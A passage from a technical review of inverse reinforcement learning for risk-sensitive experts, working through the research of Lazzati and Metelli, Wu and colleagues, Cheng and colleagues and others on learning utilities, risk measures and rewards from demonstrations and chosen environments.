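Take their choice between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing, and suppose the gamble wins half the time. If the expert has U(G) = √G and an empty wallet, the sure €50 has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √150 ≈ 6.12, so the expert takes the €50. If the expert has already earned €1,000, the same €50 gives √1,050 ≈ 32.40 and the same gamble gives 0.5 × √1,150 + 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 32.77, so the expert gambles.

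A policy that looks only at the current state can't be optimal for this expert. Lazzati and Metelli construct an example to show how much such a policy can lose. The expert earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss, then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 about 65 per cent of the time. Returns of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have nearly the same utility (2.5, 2.6 and 2.7), while a return of 0 has a utility of 0 and a return of 2 has 3.99. The best plan is to play safe after losing the toss and gamble after winning it, which gives an average utility of about 3.0. Policies that ignore the toss average only 2.6. (Lazzati and Metelli give the difference as 0.5, but the numbers in their proof imply about 0.4.)

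To plan for such an expert, they use a method from Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder that enlarges the state. Each state becomes a pair (s, y), where y is the reward earned so far. In the enlarged problem, the only reward is U(y), received at the end. A risk-neutral algorithm that solves this problem also maximises E[U(G)] in the original one. In the euro example, choosing with an empty wallet and choosing with €1,000 would be two different states.

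The enlarged problem can be huge because the number of possible totals may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a grid. With 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves about 10,000 possible totals.

All this works only because the observer knows the reward. Otherwise, the observer couldn't calculate y and would have to include the whole history in the state. Each history would then lead to its own state, as in the tree-shaped environments of Section 2, where adding up rewards doesn't help separate reward from utility.

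Leaving y out altogether causes a different mistake. Suppose the expert reaches the euro choice with €1,000 half the time and with nothing the other half. An observer who records only states and actions will see the expert gamble on half of the visits. Using the entropy-regularised model, the observer would conclude that the expert is indifferent and chooses at random, when in fact the expert always has a strict preference and follows it.

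Exponential utility is an exception because reward already earned factors out of the comparison, as Section 1 explained. An expert with exponential utility takes the sure €50 if β is below about −0.0096 and gambles if β is higher, however much is in the wallet. A risk-neutral expert also ignores the wallet. Conversely, if U is smooth and earned reward never affects the expert's choice between any two gambles, the curvature −U″/U′ must be the same at every return, so U is linear or exponential.

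So when choices depend on earned reward, the observer learns something about the shape of U. If someone gambles more readily as their winnings grow, the curvature of their U falls as the return rises, as it does for the square root. The driver with U(G) = −G² instead becomes more risk-averse as the return rises towards zero. The dependence may have other explanations, though, because an expert who minimises CVaR of the total cost may also act on what has happened so far, and so may a person who compares their winnings with a target.

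### Which utilities fit the behaviour

Lazzati and Metelli consider all continuous, strictly increasing utility functions U. They assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return over H steps lies between 0 and H, and they set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix the zero and the unit of utility. The feasible set contains every such U under which the observed policy is optimal. Equivalently, under U, the expert's action must be the best one at every combination of state, step and reward earned so far that the expert reaches.

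In their two-step example, the expert chooses between two actions that lead to these total returns:

| Return | Expert's action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The expert's action is optimal if

0.1 U(2) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.4 U(1) ≥ 0.8 U(1.5) + 0.2 U(1),

which simplifies to

U(2) − U(1.5) ≥ 2 [U(1.5) − U(1)].

Going from 1.5 to 2 must therefore be worth at least twice as much to the expert as going from 1 to 1.5. This rules out risk neutrality and every concave utility. Even a utility proportional to G² does not curve upwards enough, but one proportional to G⁴ does.

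U(1) could still be anywhere between 0 and 2, so the expert may be strongly risk-averse at lower returns. For example, utilities of 1.5, 1.6 and 2 for returns of 1, 1.5 and 2 satisfy the inequality, and an expert with these utilities would prefer a sure return of 1 to a 70 per cent chance of 2.

### Why one environment is not enough

An observer may want to use a utility from the feasible set to predict what the expert will do elsewhere, to imitate the expert, or to assess how good a course of action is from the expert's point of view. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an arbitrary feasible utility can fail at each of these tasks.

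For prediction, they use an expert who prefers an equal chance of returns of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. Both of these utilities fit:

| Return | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

If the dynamics change so that the alternative becomes a 30 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, its average utility is about 0.60 under both A and B. The expert's usual action has an average utility of about 0.51 under A and 0.75 under B, so an observer who picked A would expect the expert to switch, while one who picked B would not. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for a change of reward.

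Lazzati and Metelli give an imitation example in which an expert takes a sure return of 0.5 over a 9 per cent chance of 1. Under one feasible utility, the gamble is as good as the sure return. Under another, the sure return has a utility of 1.099 and the gamble averages 0.099. If the second is the expert's true utility, an agent that optimised the first could gamble every time and lose nearly all of the expert's utility. They note that an imitator can avoid this by copying the expert's policy without inferring the utility.

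In the example for assessment, the expert takes a sure return of 2 over a sure return of 1. The choice involves no risk, so it gives no information about U(1), which could be 0.1 or 1.1.

These proofs show that failure is possible, but they use some rather strange utilities. Almost all of the value in utility A comes from the last quarter of a point. Further assumptions can shrink the feasible set a great deal. In the prediction example, the expert's action has the same average return as the original alternative but a wider spread, so someone with a concave utility would choose it only if that utility was a straight line between 0 and 1. An observer who could assume that the expert was not risk-seeking would therefore rule out both A and B, conclude that the expert was risk-neutral over this range, and correctly predict no switch. If the expert liked risk, however, that conclusion would be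 wrong.

### What all environments together would determine

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is identifiable from enough environments in any problem with at least three states, two actions and two steps. They assume that the observer learns all of the expert's optimal deterministic policies for every possible combination of dynamics and reward.

The proof uses the standard gamble, the method for measuring utility from Section 2. Ideally, the observer would find the probability q at which a gamble that returns H with probability q and 0 otherwise is as good as a sure return. The sure return would then have utility qH. In a Markov decision process, however, both outcomes follow the same first action and so include its reward. The gamble therefore cannot be between H and 0, because reaching H requires a first reward above 0, which also raises the worse outcome above 0.

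Lazzati and Metelli get around this with three ties:

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁) U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂) U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1)

These are three equations in three unknown utilities. For example, if H = 2 and the expert is indifferent at q₁ ≈ 0.543, q₂ ≈ 0.566 and q₃ ≈ 0.707, then U(1) ≈ 1.41, as U(G) = √(2G) would give. Once the observer knows U(1), one more tie is enough to find the utility of any other return.

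The assumption is very strong because it covers infinitely many environments and requires the expert to reveal every optimal policy, whereas a real expert demonstrates only one. Without exact ties, each choice gives only an inequality. Still, the result shows that an observer who knows the reward can in principle learn everything about U, and it suggests which comparisons to look for if the observer can choose the environments.

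### Two algorithms for finite data

With a limited number of demonstrations, an observer can't tell whether the expert's policy is exactly optimal under a given U. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure how far it falls short:

C(U) = highest achievable E[U(G)] − expert's E[U(G)].

This is zero for every utility in the feasible set. In the two-step example, it is 1.40 − 1.35 = 0.05 for a linear utility.

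Their algorithm CATY-UL takes a candidate utility and decides whether to accept it:

1. Sample from each environment to estimate the dynamics.
2. Use the demonstrations to estimate the distribution of the expert's return, and calculate its average utility under U.
3. Solve the enlarged problem to find the highest average utility anyone could achieve.
4. Accept U if the shortfall, added up over all the environments, is at most some threshold Δ.

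They prove that, with high probability, the answer is correct for any utility whose shortfall is more than ε from the threshold. To test one candidate in N environments, the number of demonstrations needed from each environment grows like N²H²/ε². To test every utility whose slope is at most L with the same data, it grows like N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. With one environment, five steps, ε = 0.1 and L = 10, these formulas give 2,500 and 625 million demonstrations, leaving out constants and logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, so far fewer may be enough. Neither number depends on the number of states, because the observer only has to learn the distribution of one quantity, the return. Estimating the dynamics does take more samples when there are more states.

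TRACTOR-UL looks for a single utility that fits. It starts from a guess and finds the best policy under it. It then raises the utility of returns that the expert gets more often than this policy does, and lowers the utility of those the expert gets less often. Next, it moves the result to the nearest function that never decreases and stays within the slope limit. The algorithm repeats these steps and averages the utilities it finds.

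Suppose the algorithm starts from a linear utility in the two-step example. The best policy under that utility takes the action the expert doesn't take, which leads to a return of 1 less often and 1.5 more often than the expert's action. With a step size of 0.5, the update raises U(1) from 1 to 1.1 and lowers U(1.5) from 1.5 to 1.35. Increasing the return from 1.5 to 2 now adds 0.65 to the utility, more than twice the 0.25 added by increasing it from 1 to 1.5, so the utility is in the feasible set after one update.

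When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on one person's choices, different initial guesses led to different utilities, which is a problem if the observer reads the result as the expert's true utility. In 2001, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Dirk Ormoneit inferred utilities from behaviour in decision trees and handled the ambiguity with a prior distribution over utilities. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the prior wherever the behaviour doesn't determine the utility.

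An observer who knows the reward can also get the risk attitude wrong by assuming the wrong form for it. Liu and Liu simulated an agent whose objective mixed several measures of tail risk at levels 0.8 and 0.9, and left this mixture off their algorithm's list of candidates. The algorithm's probability converged to 1 on a similar but incorrect mixture, with levels of 0.7 and 0.9. Noise in the agent's choices was less of a problem. Even when the agent made its best choice only 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm could roughly identify an attitude that was on the list after about 100 rounds.

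### How 15 people chose

The study of 15 lab members that Section 1 mentioned used a game with four levels: low, medium, high and top. Players started at medium and chose one of three actions at each of five steps. They could stay where they were, try to climb, which moved them up a level one time in three, or cash in, which doubled the pay for staying but dropped them a level one time in five. The payments were:

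| | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | €0 | €30 | €100 | €500 |
| Try to climb | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Cash in | €0 | €60 | €200 | €1,000 |

Lazzati and Metelli explained the rules in full, then asked each participant what they would do at about 30 combinations of level, step and money earned so far. Ten people's answers depended on the money, which neither a linear nor an exponential utility would predict.

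This is suggestive, but the participants only described how they would play, and every question included the amount they had earned, which may have encouraged them to consider it. The count also includes anyone whose answers depended on money in either direction, so a participant who answered inconsistently would be counted.

Lazzati and Metelli then asked which utility best fitted the answers. For each participant, they divided the shortfall C(U) by the highest achievable average utility. They tested three fixed utilities and one they measured separately for each participant, using standard gambles between a sure amount and a chance of €5,000.

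| Utility | Average relative shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| Measured for each participant | 22% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

They take the better fit of the square root as evidence against risk neutrality. However, the measure favours concave utilities. Someone who took a sure return 28 per cent below the best one available would score 28 per cent under the linear utility, about 15 per cent under the square root and about 48 per cent under the square, even though no risk is involved. These figures are close to the averages in the table, so ordinary mistakes in a complicated game could have produced much the same ranking.

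For 12 of the 15 participants, the square root also fitted better than their own measured utility. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may not be able to apply their attitude toward single gambles in a five-step problem, or that the square root happens to suit this game. If people behave differently in longer problems, an observer can't simply measure U with a few lottery questions and use it to interpret demonstrations.

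Lazzati and Metelli leave learning both the reward and the utility to future work, and no later method appears to learn both in their model. The earlier methods that infer both use a narrower kind of environment or assume that the expert's choices depend only on the current state.

### Learning random rewards under a fixed risk attitude

In the distributional method from Section 5, Wu and colleagues fix the risk attitude and infer the distribution of random rewards. A risk-neutral expert's choices would not show how much the rewards vary, because they depend only on average rewards. A risk-averse expert avoids variable rewards, so its choices can provide this information.

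Ordinary methods look for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as that of a learner trained on the same reward. Wu and colleagues ask for first-order stochastic dominance, a much stronger condition. For every threshold z, the expert must be no more likely than the learner to get a return of z or less. When this is true, nobody with an increasing utility function would prefer the learner's returns. They measure violations by

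∫ max(F_E(z) − F_L(z), 0) dz,

where F_E(z) and F_L(z) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner get at most z. Suppose the expert always gets 1, and the learner gets 0 or 3 with equal probability. For any z between 1 and 3, the expert is certain to get at most z and the learner has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The violation is therefore 0.5 over an interval of length 2, or 1 in total.

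As the example shows, a cautious expert may violate the condition even under the true reward, because caution means giving up some high returns. The method copes with this by making the learner cautious too. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw random rewards from the current reward distributions and calculate returns for the expert and the learner.
2. Update an estimate of the distribution of the learner's return.
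3. Improve the learner's policy according to the fixed risk measure, usually CVaR at α = 0.05, with a bonus for randomness.
4. Adjust the reward distributions to reduce the violation, with a penalty for moving far from a prior.

A learner with the expert's risk attitude should end up behaving like the expert under the true reward, so the violation disappears. Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the updates approach a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer help. That point need not be the true reward. For instance, the violation is also zero if every action has the same certain reward, because everyone then gets the same return. The prior helps choose among the rewards that fit, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor prior can bias the result.

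The mean and the spread of a reward are also hard to tell apart. In the grid test from Section 5, the less popular goal had a normally distributed reward with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, that reward is worth about −1.06, compared with the certain reward of 1 at the other goal. But the expert would also have avoided a goal with a smaller, certain reward. The behaviour alone doesn't show that variability was the reason, so the method's success must have depended partly on the prior and on the limits it placed on the rewards.

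Wu and colleagues also applied the method to mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward. They described the animals' behaviour as 159 sequences of ten activities, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared the inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. The correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine signal was about 0.3. A reward model that allowed skewed distributions matched the shape of the signal better than the alternatives. This comparison is an unusual but modest outside check on an inferred reward. The researchers chose the skewed model because earlier work had found that such signals are skewed, and nobody knows whether the mice were as risk-averse as assumed in the model.

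### What a wrong risk setting could do

If the learner's risk attitude differs from the expert's, the learner may behave differently from the expert even under the true reward. The method will then treat this difference in behavior as an error in the reward and change the reward to remove it.

Wu and colleagues tested several risk settings on a simulated running robot whose expert maximised CVaR. The learned policy scored about 3,500 with α = 0.05, 3,400 with α = 0.5 and 2,900 with α = 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral. With two risk-seeking settings of another risk measure, it scored about 1,800 and 400. These scores support their conclusion that the exact setting matters little if it is roughly right, but the scores measure how well the robot ran, not how accurate the learned reward was.

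A wrong risk setting can distort the inferred reward without changing the predicted behaviour. The CVaR of a normally distributed reward is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, about 2.06 at α = 0.05 and 1.27 at α = 0.25. If the true α is 0.25 and an observer assumes 0.05, the observer can compensate by shrinking every standard deviation by 38 per cent. If all the risk comes from independent normal rewards, the return is also normal, and the two explanations agree about every choice.

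They differ when the dynamics add a risk of their own. Suppose the animal from Section 5 has a true α of 0.25 and the observer assumes 0.05. Besides the place with a sure reward of 1, the animal can now choose a path that leads to a reward of exactly 2 nine times in ten and to nothing otherwise. The worst quarter of cases averages (0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.25 = 1.2, so the animal prefers this path to the sure reward. The worst twentieth contains only failures, so the observer values the path at 0 and wrongly predicts that the animal will choose the sure reward.

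The method's policies also depend only on the current state, while the best policy for CVaR of the total return may depend on the reward earned so far. An expert whose actions depend on past rewards would not fit the model, even with the right α.

### Copying the distribution of returns

Training an agent to act like an expert does not require specifying a utility or a risk measure. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) train an agent to reproduce the whole distribution of the expert's return. They mainly study the setting where the expert's reward is known, as in utility learning.

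They compare two return distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the curves that give, for each z, the probability of a return of at most z. If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α. For example, if the distance is 0.01, the CVaRs at α = 0.05 differ by at most 0.2. Earlier methods matched only the average and the CVaR at one chosen level, so the rest of the distribution could still differ.

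The number of demonstrations needed depends on the distance used to compare return distributions. Total variation distance compares the probability of each exact return, so it treats returns of 1 and 1.0001 as no more alike than 1 and 100. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations needed to get close under this distance can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In one family of problems with 11 states and seven steps, even 999,999 demonstrations would leave an expected distance of at least 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1.

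The imitating agent has to track the reward it has earned so far, just as a risk-sensitive expert does. Suppose an expert earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss, then takes an extra 1 only if the toss gave 0, so that its total is always 1. An agent that ignores the toss and takes the extra 1 half the time has the same average return. But its total is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter, so its distance from the expert is 0.5. No policy that ignores the toss comes closer.

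To match the expert's distribution of returns, the agent only has to remember how much reward it has earned so far. For each state, step and total reward so far, it can average the expert's behaviour over all the histories that led there. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the resulting policy matches the distribution exactly, even if the expert's behaviour also depended on other details of the past.

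This leads to a simple algorithm, RS-BC, which counts how often the expert took each action at each combination of state, step and total, and copies those frequencies. To limit the number of totals, it rounds rewards to multiples of θ. With enough data, rounding adds at most Hθ to the distance, or 0.05 for five steps and θ = 0.01. A second algorithm, RS-KT, uses known dynamics and needs far fewer demonstrations.

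When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli ask the agent to match the expert's distribution of returns under every possible reward. They show that this can be done without an excessive number of demonstrations if the dynamics are known, although their algorithm assumes a subroutine that can solve a difficult optimisation problem. By matching these distributions, the agent can reproduce the expert's attitude to risk without anyone knowing what the expert values.

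However, a copied distribution doesn't show what the expert would do if the options changed. The driver with U(G) = −G² takes the long road, which has a guaranteed return of −4, when the short road has a 10 per cent chance of a crash. If that chance falls to 1 per cent, the driver switches to the short road, because its average utility is then 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × (−144) = −5.4, compared with −16 for the long road. An agent trained to reproduce the guaranteed return of −4 will stay on the long road.

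## Can well-chosen environments identify both?

If the driver switches to the short road when crashes become rarer, an observer learns something that more trips at the old crash probability could not have shown. An observer who controls the probabilities can cause such switches on purpose. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this to learn the reward of a risk-neutral expert, and Lazzati and Metelli proved that enough environments determine the utility when the reward is known. Cheng and colleagues, whose two-outcome example appeared in Section 2, use the idea to learn the cost and the risk attitude together.

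### Asking the expert to choose between gambles

In the one-step version of their model, a learner shows the expert a series of environments. The possible outcomes and their costs stay the same, but the learner sets the probability of each outcome under each action. The expert knows these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest risk. The learner knows neither the costs nor the risk measure.

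The risk measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. It is completely described by a function h, where h(p) is the expert's assessment of a gamble that costs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For a single CVaR at level α, h(p) is p/α up to p = α and 1 after that. If the gamble costs c instead of 1, the assessment is c × h(p). Changing the unit or zero of cost doesn't change how these measures rank options, so the learner can scale costs to run from 0 to 1.

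Cheng and colleagues prove that if there are at least three outcomes with different costs, then for any two different combinations of costs and risk measure, there is an environment where no action is optimal under both. The expert's choice in that environment rules out at least one of the combinations.

Suppose the outcomes have costs 0, c and 1. Action 1 has cost c with probability p, action 2 has cost 1 with probability q, and each otherwise has cost 0. The learner has two candidate descriptions of the expert, X and Y. Under X, c is 0.5 and the expert uses CVaR at α = 0.2. Under Y, c is 0.3 and α is 0.6.

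| p | q | Actions 1 and 2 under X | Actions 1 and 2 under Y | Choice under X | Choice under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.13 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.20 | 1 | 2 |

The learner learns nothing from the environment in the first row. In the second row, neither probability is above α under either description, so the expert divides both by α, which cancels. The expert then compares 0.2c with 0.08, so action 2 is better if c is above 0.4, for any α of at least 0.2.

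After using small probabilities to identify the cost, the learner can use larger ones to identify the risk attitude. Suppose it has found that c = 0.5 and must determine whether α is 0.2 or 0.6. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.15, an expert with α = 0.2 chooses action 1 and an expert with α = 0.6 chooses action 2.

Useful questions can be rare. If the learner drew p and q at random between 0 and 1, only about 5 per cent of questions would separate X from Y. At p = 1/3, no value of q separates them, because the expert is indifferent at q = 0.1 under both descriptions.

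### Why a separating environment exists

If two descriptions rank the outcomes differently, the learner can offer a choice between two certain outcomes to distinguish them. The case where the rankings are the same is harder. Cheng and colleagues reduce it to three outcomes by setting the probability of every other outcome to zero, and then use the same two gambles as in the example.

For each p, there is a q at which the expert is indifferent, and there h(q) = c × h(p). These indifference points determine both unknowns:

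1. For small probabilities, h is almost a straight line through zero, so q/p approaches c. This gives the cost.
2. At p = 1, the assessment h(p) is 1, so at the matching q it is c. The learner uses this q as the next p, finds a new q where the assessment is c², and continues until the probabilities are small. The last one gives the slope of the straight line.
3. To find h at any other probability, the learner starts a new chain there. Once the chain reaches small probabilities, the straight line gives the assessment, and dividing by c once for each step gives the assessment at the start.

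For an expert who fits X, the chain from p = 1 is 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025. After 0.1, each probability is half the previous one, so c = 0.5. The assessment at 0.025 is 0.5³ = 0.125, so the slope is 0.125/0.025 = 5 and α is 1/5.

Two descriptions with the same indifference points therefore have the same cost and the same h. If two descriptions differ in either, their indifference points must differ at some p, and any q between those points separates the descriptions. Cheng and colleagues prove this by contradiction, using the same chains. The argument guarantees that a suitable question exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it without knowing the answer.

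### Adding an unknown discount factor

Cheng and colleagues extend the result to endless tasks in which the discount factor γ is also unknown. The expert's assessment of a state is that state's cost plus γ times the risk of the next state's assessment, as in the nested method of Section 5. For any two different combinations of costs, risk measure and discount factor, there is again an environment in which no policy is optimal under both.

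If the costs or risk measures differ, the learner can make the next state depend only on the action. The expert then faces the same gamble at every step, so the one-step result applies.

If only the discount factors differ, the learner needs a trade-off between costs now and costs later. Suppose the expert is in the state that costs 1. They can move permanently to the state that costs c, or take a gamble that keeps them in the expensive state with probability p and otherwise ends all costs. Moving has a total cost of 1 + γc/(1 − γ), and gambling until it succeeds is assessed at 1/(1 − γh(p)). For a risk-neutral expert with c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, these are 1.13 and 1.16 at γ = 0.2, but 3 and 2.27 at γ = 0.8. The impatient expert moves and the patient one gambles. The value of h(p) at which the two options tie rises steadily with γ, so some p separates any two discount factors. (The slightly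 different environment in the published proof works only if the larger discount factor is above 1 − c.)

### What the theorems assume

The result requires at least three different costs because, with only two, every expert minimises the chance of the higher one. It also requires the risk measure to put bounded weight on the very worst cases. Otherwise, h may be infinitely steep at zero, and the cost can no longer be recovered from the ratio q/p.

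Suppose h(p) = √p and c = 0.5. The expert is indifferent when √q = 0.5√p, which gives q = p/4. A risk-neutral expert with c = 0.25 is also indifferent at q = p/4, so no question of this form separates them. A richer question can, such as a choice between c for certain and a gamble with a 38 per cent chance of c and a 12 per cent chance of 1. The first expert takes the certain cost and the risk-neutral one takes the gamble. The condition therefore matters for the proof, but the two unknowns may still be identifiable without it. Cheng and colleagues leave this open.

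The assumption about the form of the risk attitude is harder to do without. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, assigns c a cost of 0.5, and dislikes costs in proportion to their square. This person is also indifferent at q = p/4 and agrees with the risk-neutral expert about every one-step gamble over these outcomes. Because the learner's list contains only mixtures of CVaRs, the learner would conclude that this risk-averse person was risk-neutral and that c cost 0.25, and all the person's answers would fit that conclusion. As Section 2 showed, an unrestricted utility function can offset any stretching of the reward, and choosing the environments does not change that as long as each question has only one step.

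The learner also needs full control over the probabilities. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic in driving, where cars must obey physical laws. In their model, costs depend only on the state. To include a cost such as the fuel a manoeuvre uses, the learner would have to add it to the state description and then accept limits on which states can follow which.

### Keeping score between candidates

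To turn the theorem into a method, Cheng and colleagues give the learner a finite list of candidates, each a combination of costs and risk measure. After each choice, the learner works out every candidate's regret. This is how much worse the chosen action is than the best available one, according to that candidate. The true candidate's regret is always zero if the expert chooses optimally. Each candidate then gets a weight proportional to

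exp(−k × total regret so far),

where k is a learning rate. These are called Gibbs weights.

Suppose the expert fits X and the learner starts with equal weights on X and Y. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.08, the expert chooses action 2. Under Y, this action is assessed at 0.133 and the other at 0.1, so Y's regret is 0.033. With k = 4, the weights move to about 53:47 in favor of X.

A learner who was certain that the expert never made mistakes could rule out Y outright. Changing the weights gradually allows for an occasional wrong answer, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this might make the method more robust, though they don't test it. But it also means the weights are not ordinary probabilities. Asking the same question 20 times would raise X's weight to about 94 per cent, even though a perfectly consistent expert's repeated answers contain no new information.

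If the learner draws environments at random, the weight on the true candidate approaches 1. Each false candidate has an environment that separates it from the truth, and its regret is at least some fixed positive amount in all very similar environments. Random draws keep producing such environments, so the false candidate's total regret grows without limit while the true candidate's stays at zero. This argument holds only for a finite list that contains the true candidate. An infinite list could include candidates arbitrarily close to the truth, whose regret grows arbitrarily slowly.

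### Choosing the next question

Choosing environments at random is wasteful, so Cheng and colleagues score each possible environment by how well it distinguishes two candidates. They take the best action under each candidate, work out its regret under the other, and multiply the two regrets. (They minimise the negative of this product, which is equivalent.) The score is zero if one action is best under both candidates, and high only if the best action under each candidate is a poor choice under the other.

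For X and Y, the question in the second row of the table scores 0.1 × 0.033 ≈ 0.003. The question of this form that best separates them has q = 0.14 and any p of at least 0.6, and scores about 0.013. With p = 1, the expert chooses between the middle cost for certain and a 14 per cent chance of the highest cost.

They propose two rules for picking the next environment:

- Take the two candidates with the largest weights, and choose the environment that best distinguishes them.
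- Imagine drawing two different candidates at random according to their weights, and choose the environment with the best average score over such pairs.

The first rule is simpler, but early on, when the weights are nearly equal, the two leading candidates may not include the true one. The second rule can remove several false candidates at once.

If the learner already knows the costs, a single question can be enough to identify the person's risk measure. Cheng and colleagues prove that for L candidate risk measures, some set of L gambles over 2L + 1 outcomes has a different best gamble for each candidate. With ten candidates, the person would have to choose among ten gambles with up to 21 outcomes. Few people could do this reliably, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers use only two actions, partly because more options could lead to mistakes.

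### What the simulations tested

The first simulations used three outcomes, two actions and 36 candidates, one for each combination of three cost functions, four levels of CVaR and three ways of mixing CVaR with the plain average. In each of 25 runs, the learner could choose from 500 randomly generated environments. With k = 4, the weight on the true candidate approached 1 under every method, but fully random questions took up to 5,000 rounds. Both design rules were much faster, and the first had a slight advantage. After some exploration, the learner mostly used a small subset of the environments. In one run under the first rule, it eventually alternated between two because the candidate in second place kept changing.

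The endless version also had 36 candidates, this time with two cost functions and three possible discount factors. Learning was slower, and the second rule gave more consistent results than the first.

These tests left out the most difficult part of the problem. The candidate cost functions all used the same three costs, 0, 0.5 and 1, and differed only in which outcome had which cost. The learner had to infer the order of the outcomes, which choices between guaranteed outcomes would reveal. But the middle cost was fixed at 0.5, so the learner never had to distinguish between candidates like X and Y, where a different middle cost can compensate for a different risk attitude.

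Cheng and colleagues also tested an expert whose CVaR parameter, 0.24, was not among the learner's candidates. The learner was given the costs and 21 evenly spaced candidates from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the design rules, the weights were unsettled at first and then concentrated on a nearby candidate. Under random questions, they never settled. This was arguably the more accurate result, since 0.24 is exactly halfway between the candidates 0.22 and 0.26. A weight close to 1 shows only that a candidate fits better than the other candidates.

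A later version of the paper is about robo-advisers, automated services that manage people's investments. It proves that, with suitable questions, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of questions, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions. In simulations, fewer than 50 questions were enough for satisfactory accuracy.

### Experts who give wrong answers

Liu, Liu and Wei build on this method but assume that the agent sometimes picks the worse option. They take the losses as known and infer only the risk objective. Their update does not depend on the size of the regret. When two candidate objectives predict different answers to a question, the agent's answer shifts the odds toward the one that predicted it by a fixed factor, about 1.22 in the simulations. This factor suits an agent who picks the preferred option 55 per cent of the time.

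At that rate, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 23 more right answers than wrong ones. An agent who is right 90 per cent of the time would reach that margin in about 29 questions on which the candidates disagree. One who is right 60 per cent of the time would need about 115, which is close to the roughly 100 rounds the simulations took.

Liu, Liu and Wei prove that the weight on the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast in the long run, as long as the agent's probability of choosing correctly stays above some fixed level greater than one-half. Exponential convergence is faster than 1/√N, but this learner has an easier problem, with a finite list of candidates and fewer unknowns. With their settings of 19 candidates and a random pair of candidates in 1 per cent of rounds, and an agent who is right 90 per cent of the time, the bound is uninformative until about 200 billion questions.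 The simulations are much better evidence that the method works in practice.

### Influencing what a driver faces

A robot on the road can't ask other drivers to choose between gambles, but its behaviour affects the situations they face. Chen and colleagues use this influence to speed up Singh and colleagues' coherent-risk method from Section 5, which uses each demonstration to cut down the set of possible risk envelopes but often removes nothing new.

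The direction of a cut depends only on the cost of the expert's action under each disturbance, so the learner can estimate it in advance. The learner samples possible expert actions for each disturbance it could cause next, works out the directions of the resulting cuts, and compares them with those of earlier cuts that removed something. It then picks a disturbance at random, favouring those likely to produce cuts in new directions.

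Chen and colleagues tested this on six randomly generated systems, each with its own simulated expert, three possible disturbances and a known cost. They ran the original and active methods 30 times on each system, for 100 steps per run, and measured the error on 200 other decisions. The active method learned faster on average and varied less between runs. The original method often learned quickly too, but in some runs it got stuck on redundant demonstrations.

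They also had people follow another car in a driving simulator. Every four seconds, the leading car kept its speed, accelerated or braked. But the researchers did not use the active method to control it. They sampled the manoeuvres with fixed probabilities for all 80 stages, and then checked whether the active method would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. For one participant, the most informative stage followed an acceleration, and the active method would have chosen to accelerate with a probability of 0.42. The fixed probability of accelerating was already about 0.4, so this example gives little support for the active method. (The three fixed probabilities add up to 1.1 as printed, so at least one is wrong.)

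According to the paper, a direct comparison was difficult because participants were unfamiliar with the simulator and tended to change their driving style between runs to do better. The paper also acknowledges that people adjust their assessment of risk as they see more disturbances, whereas the method assumes a fixed envelope.

This is a bigger problem for active learning than for passive observation. The drivers had to learn the probabilities of the manoeuvres from experience. If the robot brakes more often because braking is informative, a sensible driver will start to expect more braking and leave a larger gap. The robot would then be measuring caution that it had partly caused. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by telling the expert the probabilities, but that works only if the expert believes them.

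### Would people answer as they act?

The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Liu, Liu and Wei used only simulated experts. A real person may not have the same risk attitude when answering a questionnaire as when driving.

Economists have found that the form of the question also affects how risk-averse people appear. *Context matters* compares four standard ways of measuring risk aversion, including lists of paired gambles, separate pairwise choices and questions about how to divide money between options. The inferred level of risk aversion depended more on the method than on the assumed model of preferences. If the same holds for adaptive questions, a learner could identify the right candidate for one kind of question and then arrive at a different candidate with another kind.

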